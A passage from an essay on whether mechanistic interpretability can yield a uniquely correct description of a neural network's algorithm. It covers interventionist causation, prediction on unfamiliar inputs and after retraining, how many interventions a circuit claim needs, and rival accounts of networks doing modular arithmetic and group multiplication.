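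This is a good reason not to think of a high-level state as acting on its own neurons. But it doesn't answer Kim, whose argument is about what a state causes afterwards. We can agree that (1, 0) constitutes "different" and still ask which of them caused the "no". In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) complains more generally that mechanists' principles about causes, parts and levels "remain promissory notes".

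High-level causes also seem impossible to test, as Baumgartner objected, because the levels are so closely tied. Woodward's ideal interventions require holding the outcome's other causes fixed. To test "different", we would therefore have to change it to "same" while the two neurons kept the values (1, 0).

Woodward answers that we should hold fixed only what could vary independently of the variable we are testing. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, illustrates this with a car crash. We can ask whether the wet road mattered while holding the driver's mood fixed, because the same angry driver could have been on a dry road. But a car can't travel at 50 mph without exceeding 30 mph, so to test whether exceeding 30 mph caused the crash, we have to let the car's exact speed change too.

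An interchange intervention follows Woodward's rule, since it changes B1 by changing neurons. Baumgartner's stricter rule would also rule out testing an activation, because nobody can change an activation while holding every voltage fixed.

We can change the neurons without changing "different", as in the test for conditional irrelevance. The network's answer stays the same, which is evidence that what matters is the feature the two neural states share. This answers a critic who says that no experiment can show that "different" matters if every change to it also changes the neurons. Woodward's reply needs this experiment as well as the one that changes "different", because without it total cholesterol would count as a testable cause of heart disease.

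### Whether a successful reply selects one description

These replies defend high-level causes in general, but it is harder to use them to justify one particular description. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that people who study causes usually choose high-level concepts rather than raw physics. Woodward's theory allows them almost any choice, since, as Franklin-Hall points out, it only requires that a variable be able to take at least two values.

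Woodward's version of proportionality, which was supposed to narrow this down, requires the values of the cause to match the values of the effect one to one. Franklin-Hall argues that this requirement can't be used to choose between levels, because we can always pick a suitable contrast. Suppose a pigeon pecks at anything red, and someone shows it a scarlet target. "Red rather than not red" matches "peck rather than not peck", but so does "scarlet rather than cyan". In the network, "different rather than same" matches "no rather than yes", and so does "(1, 0) rather than (0, 0)".

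Scientists don't require an explanation to cover every way in which the effect might come about. That requirement would rule out "scarlet rather than cyan", which leaves out the other shades of red. But a pigeon may also peck because someone feeds it, tickles it or stimulates its brain with electricity, so the best explanation would have to list all of these, and any other causes, alongside seeing red. For the network, the explanation would be "exactly one pair matches, or someone has overwritten the output neuron, or …".

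In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) defends Woodward's approach by arguing that it does favour moderately abstract explanations, because they strike the right balance between specific and general. Franklin-Hall's own proposal, in *The Causal Economy Approach to Scientific Explanation*, is that a good explanation balances being abstract with citing causes that make the event stable. Both ideas might explain why we prefer "different" to (1, 0) and to the long list, but they give no reason to choose between Anna's description and Ben's, which are equally abstract and equally stable.

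Franklin-Hall also distinguishes using coarser variables from leaving out steps. An account of a car that links the accelerator pedal directly to the car's speed leaves out the engine. Including the engine lets us answer more questions about what would happen if something changed, such as if a part broke. By this standard, the two comparisons in the same-or-different network belong in its description, even though "exactly one pair matches" predicts the answer just as well. However, adding steps always does better by this standard, so it gives no reason to stop before the full trace of the arithmetic.

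Woodward has also suggested criteria for choosing variables, including that they can be set independently of each other and that setting them has unambiguous effects. Anna's variables, *a* + *b* and *c*, meet both criteria, and so do Ben's, *a* and *b* + *c*. But a description whose only variables are the two sums, *a* + *b* and *b* + *c*, fails the second. If *a* + *b* is 5 and *b* + *c* is 7, the output is 9 when *b* is 3 and 12 when *b* is 0. Adding *b* as a third variable removes the ambiguity, but the three variables then determine all three original numbers, so the result is Carla's description in different coordinates.

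## Testing the description on new inputs and retrained networks

The replies to the exclusion argument leave Anna's and Ben's descriptions of the adding network tied. Another way to compare descriptions is to use each one to predict behavior nobody has observed yet, such as how the network handles an unfamiliar kind of input or what it does after more training. A contrived description may fit every run used to construct it but fail on a new one.

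### Why control of the network is not enough

Geiger, Harding and Icard build their account of good explanation on this idea. They count any mapping that gives reliable control as an implementation, even the one for the rewired circuit M\*. They think we could hardly ask for more than such a mapping if we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment. But we almost always want more than that. We see a small sample of what a network does and want to know how it behaves on other inputs, and we may also want to know what it will do after further training. A task such as summarising a text has no complete list of cases.

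One example is a child who passes the same-or-different test when the first pair consists of shapes and the second of faces. If the child compares the two items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also pass when arrows replace the faces, provided the child can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child fails, we should conclude that whatever registers sameness in the child's head works only for a limited range of objects.

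New inputs can expose a contrived mapping. The triviality theorem's mapping has the algorithm's answers built in for 16 inputs, so it doesn't specify what to do with a seventeenth. But the theorem covers every input on the list, so a researcher who knows the new inputs beforehand can add them. A successful prediction is therefore evidence for a description only if the researcher fixed the mapping before seeing the new inputs.

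Geiger, Harding and Icard also give a reason to expect simple algorithms to predict well. A system that learns a hard task from limited examples may rely on the same regularities that let us describe the task briefly. This isn't guaranteed, because a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs can be even simpler.

### Predicting when a language model will be wrong

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used familiar prompts to locate an algorithm's variables in a language model, then used those variables to predict whether the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts would be right. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

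In one of the researchers' five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find these two checks in the model on prompts with prices in dollars. They then wrote the prices in pounds, which reduced the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, and added typing errors, which reduced it to 80%.

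Their main method, counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the activity that should hold the variable.
2. Copy this activity into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the output after the exchange is the one the algorithm predicts.

If the copied activity usually has the predicted effect, the method rates the model's answer to the new prompt as probably right. Each method's score is the chance that it rates a right answer above a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

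On the familiar price prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.907, lower than the 0.955 of a probe that read activity at the last token of the prompt. When the currency changed, the probe's score fell to 0.627 and the simulation's only to 0.856. On the name task, after Chinese names replaced the English ones, the simulation scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence in its answer. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. On familiar multiple-choice questions, it did no better than the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues think this is because the questions cover subjects from law to algebra and share only their format, so the algorithm leaves out most of what the model does.

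Prediction scores generally rose with interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) until IIA was close to 1. Some variables in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two locations for a variable have similar IIA, we should prefer the one that predicts better.

That is a reasonable way to choose between locations, but the experiment helps less in choosing between algorithms. The researchers took one algorithm for each task from earlier work and didn't test alternatives. They also predicted only whether an answer would be right, and two algorithms with different steps can give wrong answers on the same inputs.

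### A sign of a rule that works against it

New inputs can sometimes distinguish algorithms that agree on all the familiar ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The strings to accept were all properly nested, like "(())", and the strings to reject all had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed either by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy.

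The researchers then showed the networks strings such as "())(", which contain equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order. One group of networks mostly rejected them, as the nesting rule requires, and another accepted nearly all of them, as a counting rule would. A small third group accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have relied on that rule in training, because it gives the wrong answer for half of the strings they had to reject. The new strings therefore distinguished two descriptions, "it counts" and "it checks the nesting", that fit all the familiar inputs equally well.

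Li and colleagues could also predict which rule a network would apply to the new strings from its attention patterns on familiar ones. In some networks, certain heads treated a position differently if closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones up to that point. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. To test whether these heads made the networks follow the rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with one type of head then followed the nesting rule less well, but networks with the more common type followed it better. Heads of the more common type had therefore made networks follow the rule less well, even though their presence predicted it.

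Li and colleagues aim to predict behaviour, so they don't insist that the pattern is part of the mechanism. But a description can predict well by picking out a side effect, so good predictions alone don't show which steps a network takes. Huang and colleagues found that causal variables were the best predictors. The two results are compatible because Huang and colleagues predicted individual answers from one model, whereas Li and colleagues predicted differences among many models. For predicting those differences, a side effect of learning a rule is as good a clue as the rule's mechanism.

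The experiment also shows that interventions on familiar inputs can mislead. Making attention equal lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and this effect was only weakly correlated with the effect on new strings. Someone who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. *Position* (2026) recommends new inputs on which the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. For example, counting brackets fails on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order.

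### What survives further training

A description of a network might also predict what the network will be like after more training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the Pythia language models through 300 billion tokens of training. In the model with 160 million parameters, one attention head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model kept doing the name task.

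The researchers worked out the algorithm this model used for the task at the end of training. It has the same steps as GPT-2's, except that some heads in the last step help by lowering the score of the repeated name. They then measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step at earlier stages of training. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, with no sudden shifts when heads changed function. Models with up to 2.8 billion parameters used similar steps, although the smallest lacked one type of head that the others used.

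This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the components that carry it out. Tigges and colleagues caution that they studied simple tasks in one family of models, and that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. They also looked only for the algorithm they had already found, so a different algorithm that fitted equally well at the end of training might have lasted just as long.

Later studies found that components can change quickly. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued to train a one-billion-parameter Llama model on data like its original training data. The overlap with the model's original circuit for recalling facts dropped sharply during the first pass through the data. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares two ways of training a model for a new task. After two passes, the model kept 59.0% of its original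 circuit if it had learned from example answers and 72.5% if it had learned by reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs. Some of this turnover may be noise, because searches on an unchanged model also return different circuits. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) addresses this by also comparing circuits found on different samples of the same data. We should expect components to change if algorithms outlast them.

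*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports a result that fits less well with the idea that a description lasts through training. Removing the language model OLMo-2-1B's circuit for the name task caused 50% to 70% damage on the paper's measure during the main phase of training, but only 9% to 13% after a short final phase on selected data. The model may have acquired backup components or a different way of doing the task. Either way, someone who had found the circuit before the final phase would have wrongly predicted the effect of removing it afterwards.

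Retraining a network from new random weights is a harder test. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention heads across such runs and found that heads in the middle layers agreed least, while the residual stream was comparatively stable. According to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), heads that attend to the preceding token appeared at roughly the same stage of training in every run of the smallest Pythia model. A description that names particular heads is therefore unlikely to fit a retrained network, but one that names types of heads may.

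### How many experiments a claim needs

Nobody can run every possible experiment on a large model, even on familiar inputs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, calculate how many experiments are needed to test a claim about a network's mechanism. They find the network that is hardest to tell apart from the real one, out of all the networks for which the claim is false. D is the average amount of evidence that one experiment provides against that network, given the best choice of experiments.

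If D is zero, the two networks can't be told apart by the permitted experiments, and no amount of data can establish the claim. For example, someone who can only see inputs and outputs can't establish how a network works if another network gives the same outputs in a different way. If D is positive, a procedure that is certain to confirm the claim when it is true, and has a probability of at most α of confirming it when it is false, needs on average at least

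log(1/α) / D

interventions, where log is the natural logarithm. Suppose we accept a 5% risk of error, so α = 0.05, and each intervention provides 0.01 nats of evidence (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). Then log(20) is about 3.0, and we need at least 3.0/0.01 = 300 interventions.

A claim about attention heads shows where a value like 0.01 might come from. Suppose we claim that exchanging the outputs of a certain group of heads changes the model's answer as predicted more than 90% of the time, and the true rate is 94%. The closest network for which the claim is false has a rate of exactly 90%, which gives

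D = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.010.

If the true rate is 92%, D is about 0.0024 and the minimum rises to about 1,260 interventions. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. Real tests need more than the minimum, because the formula gives a lower limit that the best procedures approach only as α gets very small. In a small network, the procedure that He and colleagues recommend needed a median of about 1,280 interventions for a gap of four percentage points and about 5,810 for a gap of two.

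Researchers usually run a fixed number of prompts and report the success rate they observe. Simulations by He and colleagues applied this practice to claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

He and colleagues applied the method to six versions of GPT-2 small that are between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the name task. They swapped head outputs at the last token between prompts with different right answers, and looked for the smallest group of heads that made the model switch to the other answer more than 90% of the time. This took three heads in OpenAI's original model and two in each of the other five, which differ from each other only in their random seed. The researchers also trained 30 small recurrent networks to perfect accuracy on another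 task. The smallest sufficient group had two neurons in ten of them, three in nineteen, and four in one.

In each of the five GPT-2 models that need two heads, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is sufficient. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore gives a unique result here, unlike in the XOR networks. But the result depends on the success threshold. In one of these models, the best pair succeeds 90.7% of the time, so a 95% threshold would require a third head. Knowing which heads carry the answer at the last token also explains little about how the model computed it.

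The researchers then tested claims of the form "at most this many heads suffice" on seven larger language models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Before testing each claim, they wrote it down along with the range of interventions they expected the test to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range.

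Showing that some circuit of a certain size suffices takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller one does, because one example is enough. In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, 100 interventions were enough to show that three heads suffice for recalling a country's capital. Showing that no smaller group suffices meant ruling out each of the model's 336 heads, which took 800 interventions, and each of its 56,280 pairs of heads, which took about 114,000. Ruling out a pair usually takes only two interventions. If a pair worked at least 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row with a probability of at most 1%, so two failures are enough to rule it out at the 5% level, but one is not. Two interventions for every pair add up to 112,560.

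Showing that a description is the only correct one takes a lot of work for the same reason. One successful mapping can show that a description fits, but showing that no other description fits requires ruling out every rival. He and colleagues could at least list every pair of heads, but nobody can list every algorithm and every mapping. Confirming one description also doesn't count against another that is compatible with it. With enough interventions, we could confirm that the adding network fits Anna's description, and then that it fits Ben's in the same way.

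*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers a different guarantee, about whether repeated searches return the same circuit. Across 40 searches for each of 100 image categories, two circuits for the same category overlapped by 97.3% on average. Chance in the search therefore has little influence on the result, though a different circuit might still do the same job.

### When rivals make the same predictions

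Testing new inputs doesn't help us choose between Anna's and Ben's descriptions. Suppose the adding network was designed only for non-negative numbers, and its neurons replace negative values with zero. If someone gives it −2, 3 and 4, Anna expects (−2 + 3) + 4 = 5, and Ben expects −2 + (3 + 4) = 5. The hidden neurons hold 0, 3 and 4, so the network outputs 7. Both descriptions give the same wrong answer here, and both give the right answer for all non-negative inputs.

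Retraining doesn't help us choose between descriptions either. The adding network stores the three numbers separately, so retraining it to compute either 2(*a* + *b*) + *c* or *a* + 2(*b* + *c*) requires doubling two weights. If it instead had one neuron that held *a* + *b* and another that held *c*, the first task would require doubling only one weight, while the second would still require changing two. We could then use Anna's description to predict which task requires the smaller change.

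Even when rival descriptions make different predictions, people can disagree about which new cases matter. If both inputs to the XOR networks are ½, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0, but this doesn't matter to an engineer whose inputs are always 0 or 1. A description in terms of "A or B" and "not both" makes no prediction for this case until someone decides what "or" means for a value of ½.

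Huang and colleagues had to make a similar choice. They changed only what their algorithm treats as irrelevant to the task, such as the currency of the prices. Someone who thought the model recognised typical dollar prices would consider that change relevant and wouldn't expect the model to handle the original and changed prompts in the same way. But once people have said which cases they want to predict, whether a description predicts them is a fact about the network.

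## A worked case: rival accounts of networks that do modular arithmetic

Researchers have analyzed networks that do modular arithmetic more thoroughly than almost any others, yet they have published rival accounts of how these networks work. Modular addition means adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12.

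### A network that adds angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs, and it got the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

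Nanda and colleagues claim that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. The point at angle x on a circle has the coordinates (cos x, sin x), and two identities give the coordinates of a sum:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300°, which has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.87, and 3 is at 90°, which has cosine 0 and sine 1. The sum of the two angles has cosine 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and sine −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which puts it at 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from this point, so 1 o'clock scores 1, while 12 and 2 o'clock each score 0.87.

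With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer's neighbours would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore uses five circles. On circle k, each step from one number to the next turns the angle by k × 360/113 degrees, and the five values of k, called frequencies, are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first circle, but if all five circles count equally, its total is only 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

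This claim is precise enough to test because it covers every pair of numbers, states each step, and assigns the cosine and sine for each circle to directions in the MLP layer. The formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies improved it, lowering its loss by 70%. But Nanda and colleagues deleted and replaced components and didn't swap activity between inputs, so these experiments don't directly test what happens when one number's angle replaces another's.

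### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar transformers to add modulo 59 and found a rival algorithm. They call the addition of angles the Clock and their own discovery the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network averages the two points and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. Doubling this gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. The two algorithms score a possible answer c differently:

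Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w is the angle between successive numbers. The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the right answer to 10 + 3 scores only 0.26. If the numbers are opposite each other, every answer scores 0. For example, 10 + 4 and 9 + 3 have different answers, but both midpoints are at the centre. A Pizza network therefore needs other circles to help with such pairs. Its advantage is that it needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, whereas the Clock has to multiply.

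Zhong and colleagues compared a normal transformer with one whose attention always gave every position equal weight. Both added perfectly, so their answers couldn't show which algorithm they used, but two other measurements could distinguish the algorithms. Gradient symmetricity compares the effect of slightly moving the first number's point with the effect of moving the second's. These effects are equal in the Pizza, because only the average of the two points matters. Distance irrelevance is the share of the variation in the right answer's score that remains when the distance between the two numbers is fixed. It should be low in the Pizza, where the score depends on that distance.

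| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal attention | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Equal attention | 99.37% | 0.17 |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the equal-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and to zero for pairs at certain distances. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the remaining scores and the Clock formula about 75%. These results establish that the two networks differ and that the Pizza formula describes the equal-attention network better, but they don't rule out other accounts. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in the study, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles. Some of the others used lines or three-dimensional curves, which nobody has fully explained.

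### The directions and the neurons

Nanda and colleagues' mapping uses only weighted sums of neurons, so the triviality theorem for unrestricted mappings doesn't apply to it. There is also good evidence that the network uses the directions they found. The weights that turn MLP activity into scores respond almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Deleting everything else in the layer halved the loss, while deleting the ten directions raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

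The researchers knew to look for waves because the task was addition. *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026) describes tests that keep the network and the measure the same and change only the coordinates for reading the activations. In coordinates that the network doesn't use, the measure can stay flat even after the network has become organised. Multiplication, for example, calls for different coordinates from addition. Modulo 7, 3 is 3¹, 2 is 3², and their product, 6, is 3³. Multiplying these numbers means adding their exponents, so the natural circle arranges them by exponent, and someone who looked for waves in the numbers themselves might find nothing.

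Single neurons fit the account fairly well. In Nanda and colleagues' network, one frequency explained over 85% of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons. The neurons that share a frequency, such as the 44 for frequency 14, therefore form a natural part of the network. But the algorithm doesn't determine how many neurons carry it out. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights to add modulo 31. Standard training concentrated the work in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. When every neuron received an equally strong training signal, the work spread over the equivalent of about 254. In both cases, a formula made of waves was enough to get every unseen pair right. A description in terms of circles can therefore stay accurate when a change of training method makes a list of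 the neurons involved wrong.

### Whether the Clock and the Pizza conflict

On a single circle, the Clock and the Pizza can't both be exactly right. The Pizza's midpoint is the same for 10 + 4 as for 9 + 3, so no translation can recover the difference between the two sums from it.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that this conflict doesn't arise in practice because trained networks don't use the Clock. They grouped neurons by frequency and examined each neuron's summed input before negative values were set to zero. These sums should form a circle if the network uses the Clock and a filled disc if it uses the Pizza. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' networks and found a disc in both. In hundreds of further networks, they found only slight differences between those with normal attention and those with equal attention.

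They also prove that the Clock can't occur if each sum is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. The proof adds little because its assumption already excludes the multiplication that the Clock needs, so the case against the Clock depends on the measurements. Some of these measurements still distinguish the two designs. On the researchers' measure of the gap between groups of networks, the designs are 0.77 apart in gradient symmetricity but only 0.21 in distance irrelevance. A few neurons in the normal-attention networks also receive a multiplied term.

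The scores in Nanda and colleagues' network are further evidence against a pure Pizza. If the network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula could explain only 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation in its scores, but it explained 95%. Normal attention probably adds some multiplication to a computation that otherwise resembles the Pizza. If so, the two algorithms are the ends of a scale, and researchers could measure where a given network lies on it.

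McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that both are versions of a more abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose we want to add 50 and 51 modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. The sum leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The only number below 91 with both remainders is 10, so that is the answer. Prime moduli such as 59 and 113 have no such factors. McCracken and colleagues argue that in these cases each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers that are close together on its circle, and several frequencies together single out one.

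This account doesn't conflict with either the Clock or the Pizza, because it leaves open how the network computes each wave. McCracken and colleagues place it at Marr's computational level. In MLPs with up to four layers, they could replace the neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. However, part of the account is true almost by definition, since any neuron whose activity is a wave responds to numbers that are close together on some circle. The evidence that neurons in trained networks compute waves at only a few frequencies is more informative.

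### Groups, cosets and shuffled cards

A similar dispute concerns networks that multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set whose members we can combine in pairs to get another member. One member changes nothing, every member has one that undoes it, possibly itself, and it doesn't matter how we bracket a longer combination. The numbers from 0 to 5 form a group under addition modulo 6, and within it 0 and 3 form a smaller group. Adding 1 or 2 to both members of {0, 3} gives {1, 4} and {2, 5}, and these three pairs are the smaller group's cosets. Any number in {1, 4} plus any number in {2, 5} gives a number in {0, 3}, so we can add cosets without knowing the exact numbers. McCracken and colleagues call their sets of nearby numbers approximate cosets and expect to find them in networks trained on other groups.

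The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains networks trained to combine members of a group through representations, which assign a matrix to each member so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining members. Rotation matrices do this for the numbers on a clock. On this account, the network adds angles in modular addition and multiplies matrices in other groups.

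In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same setup for shuffles of five and six cards and came to a different conclusion. Almost every neuron took only a few values, one for each coset of some smaller group. One neuron, for example, helps determine whether two shuffles together move the card in position 5 to position 1. They do so only if the first shuffle moves that card to the same position from which the second moves a card to position 1. The neuron represents the five possible positions by the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 and subtracts one shuffle's number from the other's, so a match gives zero. Negative results also become zero, so the network needs another neuron that subtracts in the opposite order. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of positions, identify the whole shuffle.

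*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that connects the two accounts. We can picture four cards as the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle as a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto each other. A matrix describes the whole movement, as in the account based on representations, while the destination of one corner identifies a coset. Wu and colleagues found such a tetrahedron in the weights of a network trained on four cards. For five cards, they found five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, with neurons for every pair of points. Representations and cosets therefore describe two aspects of the same computation, and the accounts conflict only if someone claims that either is complete.

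### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues also tested how complete each account was by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. Their program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and works in three steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads every other answer in the idealised network.
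3. Calculate how much the real network's scores could differ, and count the inputs for which the lead is still safe.

The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation makes the real network differ more from the idealised one, which weakens the guarantee. Running the network on all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of shuffles measures its accuracy directly, so an explanation is only useful here if it makes the check faster. Wu and colleagues' explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five cards. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

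This is good evidence that the combined account captures more of the network than the earlier accounts do. It doesn't prove them false, because a true explanation can be too incomplete to support a proof. More than half of the networks got a guarantee below 95%, so the combined account may be incomplete for them too. Since the proof concerns only whether the network's answers are right, a different explanation might support an equally good proof.

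### What carries over to other networks

Some regularities hold across very different networks. Researchers have found waves at a few frequencies in transformers and MLPs, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in a recurrent network, where changing the weights confirmed that the frequencies matter for accuracy. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and they prove a result that helps explain why a few are enough. By their formula, five random frequencies modulo 113 have at least an 87% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 0.5 over every other answer. The main exception, which they can't explain, is the MLP with one hidden layer and no learned encoding of its inputs. It uses all the available frequencies, and their number is about half the modulus.

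Other details don't carry over. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network learns, so we shouldn't expect a retrained network to use 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 again. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the balance between the Clock and the Pizza depended on attention strength and network width.

The accounts also make some successful predictions. The Pizza account correctly predicts that a network reduced to one circle will fail on pairs at certain distances. Nanda and colleagues used their formula to detect the adding mechanism forming long before the network got unseen pairs right, although they couldn't predict when it would start to do so. But the algorithm alone doesn't predict everything about a network. Although both kinds of network that Sager and colleagues studied added with waves, the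 spread-out ones withstood the loss of random neurons better, and the concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been nearly idle.

### Which accounts are objective

None of these accounts is objective in the strictest sense of being the only correct description. The description in terms of waves comes closest, because experiments determine which frequencies matter in a given network and which directions carry them. The remaining choices, such as where on a circle to put zero or whether to count steps clockwise or anticlockwise, are harmless. The wave description is therefore objective up to equivalence, at least for networks like Nanda and colleagues', where the waves explain nearly all the scores.

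The Pizza has a good claim to the same status in Zhong and colleagues' equal-attention network, although nobody has ruled out every rival. The Clock doesn't yet have that status in any of these networks. Its formula fits the scores of Nanda and colleagues' network well, but the multiplication it describes may be only a small part of what such networks do. McCracken and colleagues' template is real but not unique, because it is compatible with several more detailed descriptions. Representations and cosets also pick out real structure in the group networks, but neither description is unique. Wu and colleagues' combined account may be objective up to equivalence in the networks where it gives a strong guarantee of accuracy, but that guarantee can't establish this by itself.

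This case was unusually favourable because the researchers could test every input, train hundreds of networks and use long-established mathematics. They knew from the mathematics which variables to look for, but it may be a poor guide in a language model. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays and hours as for ordinary addition. One might expect it to use a circle of 12 instead when asked what month comes six months after August.
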